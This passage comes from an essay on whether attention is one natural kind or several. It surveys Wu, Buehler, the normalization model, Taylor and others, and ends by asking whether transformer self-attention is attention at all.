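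Wu's schema fits a sentry watching a gate, because Wu counts selecting a place in order to be ready to respond as attention. It fits less well when people are ready but haven't selected a place. In the Attention Network Test, a double cue speeds people up without indicating where the arrow will appear. They select the arrow when it appears, but the alerting score measures their readiness beforehand.

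Wu can also include this readiness in another way. In a review of Wu's 2023 book, *Movements of the Mind*, Taylor reports that Wu recognises vigilance as a kind of attention and defines it as a disposition to attend to a certain stimulus when it appears. Vigilance is then related to selection but isn't a case of it, much as a diet is called healthy because it keeps people healthy, though the diet itself isn't in good health. This explains why psychologists use the word "attention" for both, but the schema no longer describes everything they call attention.

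Executive attention partly fits the single-function account. In the flanker task, the participant visually attends to the middle arrow to press the correct key, and the other arrows are competitors. But Wu says that intention controls this competition, and the book identifies intention with the "central executive", the part of working memory that psychologists think directs attention. If so, executive attention is better described as a cause of attention than an instance of it.

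Taylor also doubts that the central executive can fill this role. It is supposed to direct attention for current tasks, so it is unclear where someone would store an intention to read Victorian novels next year. Some psychologists suspect that the central executive is a homunculus, the same objection Johnston and Dark raised to theories that treat attention as a cause.

### Buehler's dilemma

Buehler (2018), in *A dilemma for 'selection-for-action'*, argues that the strong claim either excludes clear cases of attention or includes too much. Suppose you are watching traffic when a bright advertisement lights up. It captures your attention for an instant, without your eyes moving, and then you attend to the traffic again. You seem to have attended to the advertisement without selecting it for any action. Research on vision supports this description. Conspicuous things attract attention within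 about 100 to 120 milliseconds, compared with 300 when people direct their attention deliberately, and they typically do so even when people try to resist.

Wu suggested that the response might be turning towards the advertisement, thinking about it, keeping it in mind or becoming conscious of it. Buehler replies that none of these has to happen. People can attend without moving. Spiders' attention can be captured, but they probably don't have thoughts about what captured it. You might forget the advertisement at once. And in experiments such as those of Kentridge and colleagues, people seem to attend to things without becoming conscious of them.

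Wu could broaden the idea of a response to cover the advertisement, but the broader idea would also cover many other cases. A sound you are not attending to may make you anxious, scenery moving past your eyes may help you keep your balance, and an old prejudice may affect your reasoning. In each case an input leads to a response, but few people would say you were attending to the sound, the scenery or the prejudice.

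The weak claim avoids the first half of the dilemma because it doesn't require attention always to guide a response. But then the advertisement may be a case of attention that Wu's function doesn't explain, and a pluralist could call it a separate kind of attention.

### Attention that no one notices

The second half of the dilemma still matters, because even the weak claim implies that people attend to everything they select for action. Sebastian Watzl thinks this is far too broad. When people switch on the light in a familiar room, they select the switch as the target of their movement, but their attention may be elsewhere. Cat Saint-Croix makes a similar point about stairs. People adjust each step to the distance between stairs but are almost never conscious of doing so.

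Wu answers that people do attend to the switch and the stairs, but automatically. We make between one and three eye movements a second and notice very few of them, so our impression that we weren't attending to something is weak evidence that we weren't. Wu's blog post *Movements of Mind. Post 2* gives the example of expert radiologists, whose eyes go almost straight to an abnormality in an X-ray. They intend to look for abnormalities, but they don't plan each eye movement.

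This shows that people can attend without noticing, but not that they do so whenever they select something for action. A camera can record where a radiologist looks, but if the only evidence that someone attended to a light switch is that their hand reached it, Wu's explanation risks the circularity that Anderson criticised. An independent test might measure whether people who reach for a switch also become better at detecting a faint mark on it.

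Wu also appeals to textbooks that define attention as selection for further processing. If such selection is enough for attention, then so is selection for action, since guiding an action is a kind of further processing. But cells in the retina also select light for further processing, and Wu denies that this is attention. The definition must therefore cover only selection by the *subject*. Critics can then ask whether a person who flips a switch while thinking of something else has selected the switch in that sense.

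### Judging the size of circles

In *Seeing Circles*, Buehler argues that scientists recognise selection for a task without attention. The main example is a 2009 experiment by Joo, Shin and Chong. Participants watched a rapid stream of letters, each shown for 59 milliseconds, and had to identify a digit among them. They also had to judge whether a group of circles on the left or one on the right had the larger average size. People normally miss a second target that appears between 200 and 600 milliseconds after the first, an effect called the attentional blink. But participants judged the circles correctly on 69.0 per cent of trials when they also had to identify the digit, and on 68.9 per cent when they didn't.

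The researchers concluded that information about the circles' average size remains available without "focused attention". Buehler takes this as evidence that people can select an average to answer a question without attending to the circles. Wu replies that the researchers denied only the need for *focused* attention, and that they also said people judge averages best in a "distributed attention mode".

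Wu seems to be right about what the researchers meant, but distributed attention resembles the diffuse attention that Rosenholtz regards as an addition to rescue a failing theory. Wu can avoid her criticism by defining distributed attention as nothing more than selecting a property of a group, such as its average, for a task. But then anyone who reports the average has attended to it by definition, so no experiment of this sort could count against the weak claim.

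Buehler also cites the N2pc, an electrical brain signal recorded at the back of the head that psychologists associate with attentional selection. In a 2006 study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, the signal for the second target vanished when the first task was demanding. Buehler thinks such signals could eventually replace behaviour as the test of attention. Wu replies that researchers calculate the N2pc by subtracting the activity on one side of the head from that on the other, so it can appear only when the target is to one side. Many experiments on the attentional blink show everything in the centre, where no N2pc could appear even for a target that people identify and report.

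This is a good reason not to treat the N2pc as a general test. The signal may still be useful when targets appear to one side, as they did in the 2006 study. But Buehler acknowledges that no one had recorded it while people judged the circles. Since that task involves comparing the left with the right, a difference between the two sides might not show much anyway.

### Attending to thoughts

Mark Fortney accepts that some selection for action is inattentive and tries to improve Wu's condition. Fortney, in *Unity in the Scientific Study of Intellectual Attention* (2019), is concerned with attention to things that people remember or think about and no longer perceive. Fortney finds a shared assumption in three kinds of experiment:

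- In retro-cueing, psychologists infer that people attended to the remembered item that the cue indicated.
- In refreshing tasks, people read words aloud one at a time. When they see a dot, they have to think of the previous word and say it, and psychologists infer that they attended to that word.
- In n-back tasks, people see letters one at a time and press a button when a letter matches the one *n* places earlier. They are faster and more accurate when they have to compare it with the last letter, and many psychologists explain this by saying they were still attending to that letter.

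Fortney concludes that people intellectually attend to something if they use a thought or memory of it to guide a *primary* task. A task is primary if the person gives it all or most of the mental resources that would help with it.

This responds to another of Watzl's examples, in which someone absorbed in a conversation thinks about a cup at the back of their mind. Suppose a fifth of the person's mental resources could help with thinking about the cup, but half of these are being used for the conversation. The conversation is then a primary task and thinking about the cup is a secondary one. Fortney's condition does not imply that the person is attending to the cup. With a similar change, Wu's condition would not imply that someone who picks up a cup during a conversation attends to the cup.

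But Fortney's condition is still consistent with automatic attention to the cup, because it does not cover secondary tasks. Like Wu's retreat from the strong claim to the weak one, Fortney's change makes the account easier to defend but limits it to fewer cases.

Fortney's evidence for the restriction is also weak. Some researchers discard responses that come more than 300 milliseconds after a tone, and others discard wrong answers. Fortney thinks they do this to keep only responses from people who took the task seriously. But the tone tells people when to answer, so a time limit also controls how long they have had to think. Researchers discard trials for many reasons like this, such as when a cough triggers the recording equipment.

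### Whether a function can make a natural kind

On Boyd's account, the members of a natural kind share a common mechanism, and Wu's theory does not require attention to have one. But a shared function can sometimes support predictions by itself. The wings of birds, bats and bees evolved separately and differ in structure, yet if we learn that an unfamiliar animal can fly with its wings, we can predict that they are light for their size, because flight requires it. Knowing that something is a mousetrap supports few other predictions about it, because a spring trap, a bucket of water and a patch of glue have little in common besides their function.

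If attention resembles wings, the need to select should make different cases similar in predictable ways. Researchers might expect a cue to help people use one item and make them somewhat worse at using the others, in both perception and memory. Retro-cueing results broadly fit this. But an ideal observer would also do better after learning which item was likely to be tested, so the similarity may come from the tasks rather than the participants. Arrows that predict nothing can improve detection. If they also improved memory, that would be stronger evidence of a similarity in the participants, because an ideal observer would ignore them.

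More specific predictions have less support. In *Color first, space next, orientation last* (2025), retro-cues helped people soonest when they indicated a colour, later when they indicated a place, and latest when they indicated an orientation. The researchers think the underlying processes may differ substantially, even though colour and orientation are both features. Souza and colleagues found that how much older adults benefited from attending to places was only weakly related to how much they benefited from attending to memories. People who would probably have missed a second letter in a rapid stream could still judge the average size of circles.

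On looser accounts of natural kinds, Wu's function seems to put attention in much the same position as emotion. Selection for action could be a background idea for research, as affective appraisal was in the work on lambs, while researchers use narrower categories to make successful predictions. That would support the view that it is indeterminate whether attention is a natural kind. The case for a single kind would be stronger if the need to select had led different brains, or different parts of one brain, to similar solutions, as the demands of flight led different animals to develop wings.

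## Is there a common mechanism or structure behind the varieties?

Different parts of the brain might share a calculation called normalization, which divides each neuron's activity by the activity of a pool of neurons. Researchers introduced the idea in the early 1990s to explain why a neuron in the visual cortex that responds to vertical lines responds less when horizontal lines lie across them, even though horizontal lines alone have no effect on it. In *The Normalization Model of Attention*, Reynolds and Heeger (2009) added attention to this calculation, and some philosophers now think it can unify effects that seemed to need separate explanations. But most philosophers who want a single account of attention look for something about the whole mind, such as how a person orders their thoughts and perceptions.

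### Multiply, then divide

In the model, a neuron's "drive" is how strongly it would respond to what is on the screen if no other neuron affected it. Attention multiplies the drive by a gain, which is 1 for things the person isn't attending to and more than 1 for things they are. The neuron's response is then

(gain × drive) ÷ (total of gain × drive across the pool + a constant).

The constant determines how strong the drive must be before the response starts to level off.

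Suppose a red bar and a green bar each give a separate neuron a drive of 10, these two neurons are the whole pool, and the constant is 5.

| Situation | Red bar's neuron | Green bar's neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Red bar alone, no attention | 10/15 = 0.67 | 0 |
| Both bars, no attention | 10/25 = 0.40 | 10/25 = 0.40 |
| Both bars, gain of 3 for red | 30/45 = 0.67 | 10/45 = 0.22 |
| Both bars, gain of 3 for both | 30/65 = 0.46 | 30/65 = 0.46 |

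When the person attends to the red bar, the response to the green bar falls from 0.40 to 0.22, although attention does not act directly on the green bar's neuron. *Are neuronal mechanisms of attention universal across human sensory and motor brain maps?* notes that the gain in this model only enhances responses, and the suppression comes from the division. With a gain of 3, attending to the red bar has the same effect on its neuron as removing the green bar. The recordings behind the theory of biased competition showed much the same pattern.

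The model also explains why laboratories had disagreed about how attention affects a neuron's response to a single stimulus. Some found that attention multiplied the response by the same factor at every contrast. Others found that it worked like an increase in contrast, which helps with faint stimuli but makes little difference to high-contrast ones because the neuron is already near its maximum response.

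Both patterns follow from the formula. If the stimulus is small and attention spreads widely around it, the gain multiplies the drive in both the top and the bottom of the fraction. With a constant of 5 and a gain of 3, the response to a faint stimulus with a drive of 5 rises from 5/10 to 15/20, an increase of 50%. The response to a bold stimulus with a drive of 95 rises from 95/100 to 285/290, an increase of only about 3%. But if the stimulus is large and attention is narrow, most of the pool is outside the attended area, so the bottom of the fraction changes much less. If it didn't change at all, the response would triple whether the stimulus was faint or bold.

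Reynolds and Heeger concluded that the conflicting results came from differences in the stimuli and in how widely the animals spread their attention, which experimenters had not usually controlled. *Temporal attention affects contrast response function by response gain* reports that later studies of attention to places found both patterns, depending on the size of the stimulus and the spread of attention. But attention to a feature produced the fixed multiplication whether people attended to a wide or a narrow range of features.

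Other researchers have applied the model more widely. *hMT+ activity predicts the effect of spatial attention on surround suppression* uses it to explain how attention changes the effect of a moving surround on people's judgments of motion. *Behavioral engagement facilitates auditory neuron responses beyond their receptive fields* adapts it to neurons that respond to sound.

### What the model leaves out

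The model doesn't explain how an instruction or a cue raises the gain for one bar and not the other. Anderson made the same complaint about biased competition. Reynolds and Heeger deliberately left out cells and circuits because they thought it was too early to look for them. If their model is right, attention to places and attention to colours share a calculation, but different circuits may carry it out. Whether a shared calculation counts as the common mechanism that Boyd requires of a natural kind again depends on how coarsely we describe mechanisms.

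It is also unclear where attention enters the calculation. In *A Normalization Model of Attentional Modulation of Single Unit Responses*, Lee and Maunsell (2009) assumed that attention works only through normalization, and their model reproduced key effects of attention too. The evidence for normalization is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular account of how attention works through it.

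Some limits on attention seem to arise after visual processing. According to the review *Visual attention*, when people miss a second target during the attentional blink, the electrical brain signals associated with early vision, and even with recognising the target's meaning, are normal. Only a later signal, associated with storing the target in working memory, is weaker.

People are also slow to respond to the second of two signals when the two come less than about 200 milliseconds apart. This happens even when they see one signal and hear the other, and answer one by hand and the other by voice, so competition within a single visual area can't be the cause. Normalization might also operate at later stages of processing, but recordings from the visual cortex don't show that it does.

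Rachel Denison, Marisa Carrasco and David Heeger have extended the normalization model to attention that people direct to particular moments. Yet Denison thinks attention needs several explanations, so even someone who develops normalization models need not expect them to unify attention.

### Attention as amplification

Fazekas and Nanay are more optimistic in *Attention is Amplification, not Selection*. They point out that increasing the contrast of the red bar would also strengthen the response to it and weaken the response to the green one, even if no one were attending to either. Attention makes the brain respond as if the stimulus had changed when it hasn't. They argue that in every kind of attention, something other than the stimulus amplifies the signals that feed into normalization.

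On this view, normalization does the selecting, and attention only strengthens the input to normalization. Fazekas and Nanay compare attention to a magnifying glass, which isn't selective, although the person holding it chooses where to point it. They also cite cases in which attention seems to amplify without selecting. In an experiment by Carrasco and colleagues, an attended striped patch with 22 per cent contrast looked the same as an unattended one with 28 per cent.

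But those people had still selected one patch rather than the other. Fazekas and Nanay attribute this to a separate control system that directs attention, and they use the word "attention" only for what happens next. Posner, however, calls that control system an attention network. Fazekas and Nanay also report that Wu, using the same model, identifies attention with the output of the division. All sides can agree on what happens at each step, so better recordings won't settle which step should be called attention.

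Amplification has one advantage over selection, in that it could explain alertness, a variety of attention that selection leaves out. In the last row of the table, the gain goes up for everything, and both responses rise equally, from 0.40 to 0.46. The same could happen in an alert sentry who has nothing to select. But alertness might work differently, for instance by making people quicker to act on whatever they perceive.

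### A calculation found everywhere

The main objection to unifying attention in this way is that normalization is too common to distinguish attention from other processes. Cells in the retina use it to measure light relative to the average around them, and the brain seems to use it to recognise objects and to combine information from different senses. Reynolds and Heeger suggest that evolution may have adapted existing normalization circuits for attention.

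Fazekas and Nanay reply that attention is a particular kind of amplification of the input to normalization, not normalization itself. The retina normalizes signals, but only the light changes their strength beforehand. When a sea slug learns to associate two stimuli, a form of amplification occurs in its nerve cells, but it doesn't act on signals that feed into normalization.

This deals with the retina and the sea slug, but "something other than the stimulus" could be almost anything. Running, for example, strengthens responses in a mouse's visual cortex. If it does so by amplifying the inputs to normalization, Fazekas and Nanay's definition seems to imply that a mouse attends to whatever is in front of it just by running. Xia and colleagues might accept this, but many people would take it as a reason to reject the definition.

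Fazekas and Nanay could reply that amplification is only the core of a larger mechanism and isn't enough for attention. The rest can vary between tasks or species. This reply fits Zénon and Krauzlis's experiment, in which silencing part of the superior colliculus impaired the monkeys' performance but didn't reduce their visual cortex's stronger response to the cued patch. The core could have been working while another part failed.

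However, this makes the unity much weaker. The part that all cases of attention supposedly share did not make the difference between success and failure in that experiment. Lawnmowers and ambulances can both have petrol engines, and a mechanic can use some knowledge of one to repair the other, but they don't form a useful category for most other purposes. Fazekas and Nanay also limit their claim to humans and the animals that researchers have studied. They allow that a creature with no nervous system could, in theory, show all the behavioural signs of attention.

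### A unitary concept for half the cases

In *Attention as a Unitary Concept*, Reeves (2020) defends the unity of attention without relying on any particular mechanism. Ordinary people think of attention as one thing, as they do memory. Reeves considers selection the basic process of attention and tries to define it precisely enough to determine whether an experiment tests it.

In Reeves's model, a person gives each input a weight. The weight is 0 for inputs they ignore, higher for inputs they use, and negative for inputs they notice but actively reject. The weights must serve a goal, and the person tries to minimise

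λ × cost + (1 − λ) × error.

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher the more the person cares about saving time and effort. For example, suppose careful proofreading takes 8 units of time and effort and has an error of 2, while skimming takes 3 units and has an error of 6. If λ is 0.2, careful proofreading scores 3.2 and skimming 5.4, so the person should proofread carefully. If λ is 0.8, the scores are 6.8 and 3.6, so the person should skim. Someone who has no goal, or who produces no response, isn't selecting in Reeves's sense.

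Researchers have to add details to this framework before it can predict anything. In an experiment by Reeves and Sperling, people watched a stream of letters for a target, then switched to a stream of numerals and reported what they saw. They often reported the numerals in the wrong order, even after extensive practice. Reeves and Sperling explained this with a window of attention that opened after about 180 milliseconds and then faded. People first reported the numerals that had received the most attention, rather than those that had appeared first. With three parameters, the model predicted more than 500 of one person's scores. But for two of the three participants, the delay depended on the speed of the numerals, contrary to one of the model's assumptions.

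Reeves doesn't define attention by its benefits, because focusing can make people worse at a task. In one experiment, people were slower and less sensitive to certain letters when they focused on two of four places than when they attended to all four. This counts against using James's list of benefits as the cluster of properties that makes attention a natural kind.

Reeves thinks normalization may help explain selection but is not part of what selection *is*, so new discoveries about neurons would not threaten the definition. But the definition covers less than the title suggests. Reeves estimates that selection is relevant to only about half of the common uses of "attention". Even for some of these, such as vigilance and working memory, researchers mostly use selection to test the ability, not to define it. Being an attentive person rather than an easily distracted one is a state, not a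 process of selection. Reeves admits that selection alone is "not general enough to satisfy lay intuition", so it is better described as an important variety of attention than as the whole of it.

### Four accounts of the attending mind

Prinz, Mole, Watzl and Jennings each propose that some feature of how the mind as a whole works unifies attention. Taylor (2015), in *Against Unifying Accounts of Attention*, judges such theories by two criteria. A theory must classify clear cases correctly, though it may classify borderline cases either way, and it must not be circular.

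Prinz holds that people attend to information if and only if it is available to working memory. The attentional blink supports this, since people seem to recognise the second target but fail to store it, and it is natural to say they didn't attend to it. Taylor's counterexample is the belief that Canberra is the capital of Australia. You have probably held this belief for years, and it was available to you the whole time, because information can be available without being used. But you weren't attending to it until you read this paragraph.

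Prinz could answer that dormant beliefs lack gamma synchrony, a pattern in which neurons fire in step at a high frequency, and which Prinz thinks is how the brain makes information available. Taylor replies that gamma synchrony was linked to availability because the two went together, so if dormant beliefs are available without it, the link is wrong. A simpler repair would be to limit the theory to information from the senses, as De Brigard and Prinz do, but the theory would then no longer cover a student attending to a proof.

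Taylor makes a similar objection to Wu. Someone who buys a tin of soup relies on the belief that they have a tin-opener at home. That belief guides the purchase, but the person isn't attending to the tin-opener.

According to Mole's theory, a person performs a task attentively if and only if none of the mental resources that could serve it are occupied with something else. Mole calls this condition cognitive unison. It explains how very different processes can all be attention, because following a conversation and looking for car keys use different resources, but either task can meet the condition. The theory also correctly implies that Kahneman's schoolboy, who reads a detective story in class, is not attending to the lesson, since the story occupies resources he could use to follow it.

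The drowsy schoolboy, whose mind isn't on anything else, is a harder case for Mole's condition. Taylor illustrates the problem with two drivers. One uses only 10 per cent of the resources she could devote to driving and leaves the rest idle. The other uses 95 per cent for driving and the remaining 5 per cent to think vaguely about dinner. By this condition, the first is driving attentively and the second isn't, although the second is driving far more carefully.

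Mole could say that the second driver is attending to a combined task, driving and thinking about dinner, but it would be odd if she attended to the combination without attending to either part. He could instead require only that *some* of the relevant resources serve the task, but then people would nearly always be attending to their walking. He could also measure attention by the share of the relevant resources that a task receives. This would rank the two drivers correctly, but the theory would no longer depend on unison and would be much closer to Kahneman's view that attention is effort.

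Watzl originally proposed that conscious attention structures the stream of consciousness, so that some parts of it are more central than others. When a listener's attention moves from the singer to the piano, for example, the piano becomes central to their experience and the singing becomes peripheral, though they can still hear both. Taylor finds this circular, because it is hard to explain "peripheral" without saying that the listener is attending more to something else. The word can't refer to position in the visual field, since people can attend to things at its edge.

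In later work, Watzl describes attention as managing a person's priorities among the things on their mind. This helps with two of the cases that were difficult for Wu's theory. A bright advertisement can briefly take priority without guiding any action, and a light switch can guide someone's hand while remaining a low priority. But Fazekas and Nanay point out that normalization already gives some stimuli priority over others without attention, as when a bold stimulus suppresses the response to a faint one. Watzl could answer that a neuron's priorities are not the person's. He would then need a way to identify the person's priorities without first working out what the person is attending to. He could identify them by their influence on thought and action, but that would make his theory similar to Wu's.

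Jennings defines attention as mental selection that the subject directs. By this definition, a neuron that responds only to light in one place selects but doesn't attend, because no subject directs the selection. The bright advertisement is a problem for this definition too, since the subject doesn't seem to direct attention to it. Jennings could deny that this is attention, but that would rule out much of what James called passive attention. Alternatively, the subject's interests might count as directing the selection. That is plausible when people notice their own name spoken into the ear they are ignoring, but less so when they notice a meaningless flash.

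### What the disagreement shows

Taylor thinks these difficulties give us reason to stop looking for conditions that all cases of attention meet. If "attention" is a family resemblance term, each theory can still be right about some cases. For example, some attention makes information available to working memory, and some guides action. Taylor presents this as a challenge to monists, not a refutation, since a better theory may yet appear.

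Disagreement among monists is weak evidence that they are all wrong. Scientists once disagreed about whether heat was a fluid or a form of motion, but it didn't follow that there were two kinds of heat. Philosophers have also had trouble defining "knowledge" and "cause", so attempts to define attention may have failed more because definitions are hard to give than because of anything particular to attention.

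Some of the counterexamples, such as the beliefs about Canberra and the tin-opener, show only that a condition is too broad. Pluralists agree that no one is attending to these things, so the examples are a reason to tighten the condition, not to divide attention into kinds. Such examples are convincing only because people with very different theories agree about them, which suggests that these people share at least a rough concept of attention.

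The history of the normalization model is another reason for patience. In 2009, Reynolds and Heeger showed that a single calculation could produce both of the conflicting results about contrast, depending on the size of the stimulus and the spread of attention. Until then, a pluralist could have cited those results as evidence that attention affects neurons in two fundamentally different ways. Other differences between varieties of attention may turn out to have similar explanations.

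Burnett thinks much of the philosophical debate neglects how twentieth-century science made attention an object of study, through practices that treated people as instruments or as parts of control systems. If he is right, even agreement among monists might reflect the experiments they all rely on more than the nature of attention.

The best evidence for pluralism is alertness, which the theories leave out altogether. Taylor points out that Prinz, Wu, Mole and Watzl would all have to deny that alertness is a form of attention, and doubts that philosophers are in a position to correct psychologists about this. But according to *Visual attention*, most cognitive scientists who study attention in the laboratory are concerned with selection, while using the word to mean staying alert and aware is more typical of clinical and sports psychology. A monist could therefore exclude alertness and still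 agree with much of the science.

Excluding alertness would still leave more than one mechanism. The same review concludes that attention is "not one thing" but a collection of mechanisms, and it calls the singular noun a misnomer. Some of these mechanisms resolve competition between objects in the visual system, and others control what enters working memory or which response a person makes. But the review describes them all as *selection* mechanisms, so a monist about the concept could accept everything it reports about the brain.

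## Is "do machines attend?" one question or several?

Machine-learning researchers adopted the word "attention" in 2014 for part of a translation program. Such programs had used one network to turn a sentence into a list of numbers and a second network to produce the translation from that list. The list was the same length for a five-word sentence as for a fifty-word one, and the programs translated long sentences badly. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio kept a separate list for each word of the original. Before producing each word of the translation, the second network gave every original word a weight and used the weighted sum of the lists. They described this both as a search for the relevant words and as a mechanism of attention.

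Broadbent proposed a filter that protects a narrow channel from too much information. Bahdanau and colleagues used attention for nearly the opposite purpose, to avoid passing the sentence through a narrow channel.

In 2017, Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues introduced the transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, in the paper "Attention Is All You Need". Earlier designs had mostly added attention to recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time. The transformer instead made attention its main operation and ran several copies of it in parallel, as *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) explains.

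### What self-attention computes

A transformer represents each word, or piece of a word, as a vector, which is a list of numbers. At first, the vector for "bank" is the same beside "river" as beside "deposit". *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes self-attention as the step that makes it depend on its neighbours. The network multiplies each word's vector by three grids of numbers, which it has learned in training, to get three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. The match between one word's query and another word's key determines how much of the second word's value goes into the first word's new vector. For all the words at once, the calculation is

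softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V.

Q, K and V contain all the queries, keys and values. QKᵀ gives a score for every pair of words. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in each key, stops the scores from growing just because d is large. Softmax then turns each word's scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

Suppose the text is "muddy river bank", and the scaled scores for the query from "bank" are 2 for "river", 1 for "muddy" and 0 for "bank". Softmax raises e, about 2.72, to the power of each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1. It then divides each result by their total, 11.11, to get weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first numbers in the value vectors for "river", "muddy" and "bank" are 10, 20 and 40, the first number in the new vector for "bank" is their weighted sum, about 15.

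Every word gets some weight unless the designers have masked it, because e to any power is more than zero. In models that generate text, for example, a mask gives later words a weight of exactly zero. Researchers use other ways of turning scores into weights, too. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) describes "hard" attention, which gives all the weight to the word with the highest score (or, in one version, shares it among words that tie). *Computing with Coupled Oscillator Networks* (2026) also lists sigmoid attention, which calculates each weight from that word's score alone.

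| Word | Scaled score | Softmax weight | Hard weight | Sigmoid weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.88 |
| muddy | 1 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.73 |
| bank | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.50 |

Each copy of the operation is called a head. The largest version of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 heads in each of its 96 layers. The "self" in self-attention means that the queries, keys and values all come from the same text, not that the model attends to itself. In cross-attention, the queries come from one text and the keys and values from another, as in machine translation.

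### What the name of a component can show

*Is GPT-4 conscious?* (2024) argues that GPT-4 has attention, one of its proposed building blocks of consciousness, "as ably as humans do", because transformers use attention heads to select parts of a prompt. It adds that GPT-3's 96 heads let the model attend to 96 parts of its surroundings at once, while people manage two to four. But a single head can draw on many parts at once. The one in the example drew on three words, and a head in GPT-3 can draw on about two thousand. So the number of heads doesn't measure how many things the model can attend to, even if the model can attend.

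Whether a machine can attend depends on what attention is. Most of the philosophers and psychologists in this dispute were arguing about people and animals, so the implications of their positions for transformers largely have to be inferred. The implications given here for monists, pluralists and eliminativists are such inferences, not their own conclusions.

For a monist such as Wu, "do machines attend?" has one meaning, which is whether a machine ever selects something in order to respond to it. But Wu requires a *subject* that selects, so a cell in the retina does not attend to the light it responds to. For the same reason, an attention head does not attend. A transformer could attend only as a whole system, and only if that system were capable of action.

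Whether a machine attends may depend little on whether it has a component called "attention". In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) discuss a simulated rodent that learned from rewards to control a virtual body in four tasks. It is based on recurrent networks, not a transformer. They think that learning from feedback to pursue goals is enough for agency. If that is also enough for action in Wu's sense, the rodent attends to whatever it selects to guide its movements, without needing self-attention.

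The other machine is PaLM-E, a transformer that plans a robot's movements from camera images and written instructions. The researchers trained both PaLM-E and the unit that controls the robot to imitate what people write and do, so Butlin and colleagues suggest that the whole system may be imitating planning rather than planning. PaLM-E uses self-attention throughout, but it is a doubtful case of attention by Wu's standard. Someone who thinks that imitating planning can amount to planning would count it as attending, but that disagreement is about agency, and inspecting the weights can't settle it.

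Prinz, another monist, identifies attention with availability to working memory. According to *From generative AI to the brain* (2025), self-attention has something in common with working memory, because a transformer's context window, the text it can draw on, represents past states. If the context window were working memory, Prinz's account would seem to imply that a language model attends to everything in it at once, perhaps a whole book. Prinz could reply that working memory holds only what a system can readily use, which may be less than the context window contains. *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models* (2024) supports this distinction. It reports that transformers get worse at matching a letter with an earlier one as the distance between them grows, even though the earlier letter is still in the context window.

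Iennaco describes attention as an embodied process that living organisms need in order to regulate their behaviour and sustain themselves. This doesn't show that a language model, which has no body to maintain, cannot attend, because a process that is essential to organisms can also occur elsewhere. For example, mammals need a heart to circulate their blood, but a machine can circulate it too.

### Three questions for the pluralist

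A conceptual pluralist would ask what "attend" means before answering. If it means selection, the question is whether a machine uses some of the available information rather than the rest. If it means executive attention, the question is whether the machine can produce the response its task requires even when something in the input favours a different one. If it means alertness, the question is whether the machine is more prepared for whatever comes next at some times than at others. A "yes" to one question would not be evidence for a "yes" to the others.

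Even the question about selection has different answers for a component and for the whole system. In the example, "bank" took something from every word, so if selecting requires leaving something out, softmax does not select. In Reeves's model of human attention, a weight can be zero or negative. But a language model that combines information from every sentence of a report may still give an answer that depends on only one of them. The system would have selected that sentence for its answer, even though none of its heads gave the others zero weight.

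The formula has no term for responses, so it leaves open how well a transformer resolves conflicts between them. Alertness is harder to make sense of, because an ordinary language model does no calculations between requests and so has no counterpart to the sentry on a quiet night. A system that continuously monitors a video could have a counterpart, if a warning made it more sensitive to whatever appeared next. A pluralist could therefore say that a machine selects, resolves conflicts badly and is never alert, and would see no further question about whether it *really* attends.

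### Subconcept or homonym?

In Taylor's patchwork theory, scientists adapt the concept of attention when they study subjects on whom the usual tests don't work, such as infants and bees. Unlike infants, language models can follow instructions, but their reaction times are not much use as a measure of attention. For a text of a given length, a standard transformer does the same amount of calculation for each word it produces, whether or not a cue has made the task easier. Researchers could instead change one part of the text and see whether the model's answer changes.

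That could lead to a new subconcept of attention. The table compares it with self-attention, using Taylor's four features. Applying these features to machines extends the theory.

| | Self-attention | A subconcept for whole systems |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | One operation in a network | The whole system |
| Technique | Read the weights | Change part of the input and compare the answers |
| What counts as attending to something | Giving it a high weight | Giving an answer that depends on it and not on its competitors |
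| What it covers | Positions in a text | Systems and the parts of the input they use for a task |

Self-attention can be made to fit the four headings, but so can many things that are not attention. It would have a better claim to be a subconcept if the weights revealed what a system had selected, as gaze does for infants. People have often read the weights that way, for instance by looking for the words with the highest weights when a network classifies a film review as hostile. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) introduces the long debate over whether the weights explain a model's output.

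The formula gives one reason for doubt, because a word contributes its weight multiplied by its value. If the numbers in the value vector for "river" were all close to zero, "river" would contribute almost nothing despite its weight of 0.67. Later layers also mix the results again. The weights are therefore, at best, evidence of what the system selected. But machine-learning researchers use "attention" to mean the weighting itself, so the weights cannot misrepresent attention in their sense.

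The origin of the term also counts against calling self-attention a subconcept. In Taylor's theory, scientists form a new subconcept to suit what they want to find out and the constraints they work under. Bahdanau and colleagues were trying to build a better translation program, not to find out what one attends to, and they used the term for one of its parts.

A better reason to see a real connection is that softmax and the normalization model of the visual cortex both divide each item's strength by a total. In that model, attention multiplies the input to a neuron before the division. Adding to a score before softmax does much the same, because raising a score by about 1.1 triples the number that softmax divides. Two words with equal scores each have a weight of 0.5. If one score goes up by 1.1, the weights become 0.75 and 0.25. In the normalization model, tripling the input from one of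 two equal bars also leaves it with three times as much as the other. In both cases, the other item is suppressed although nothing has acted on it directly.

The two calculations differ, however. The normalization model adds a constant to the total, so a neuron responds more to a bold bar on its own than to a faint one. With softmax, a word on its own always gets a weight of 1, whatever its score.

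The division also probably has little to do with attention on either side. Sigmoid attention doesn't divide by a total, but researchers still call it attention. If the score for "river" rises from 2 to 3, the softmax weight of "muddy" falls from 0.24 to 0.11, but its sigmoid weight stays at 0.73. Language models also use softmax at the end to turn scores for possible next words into probabilities, and that step isn't called attention. Cells in the retina scale their responses by a similar division without attending to anything. So the division is neither necessary nor sufficient for what machine-learning researchers call attention, and it isn't sufficient for what psychologists call attention.

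Self-attention therefore seems closer to a homonym of attention than to a subconcept of it. The name reflects a real resemblance, as with the computer mouse, but studying mice wouldn't explain how the device works. This is a judgement, and someone who cares mainly about broad similarities could resist it, because both kinds of attention give some information more influence than other information. But recipes and elections do this too, so the similarity seems too broad to settle the question.

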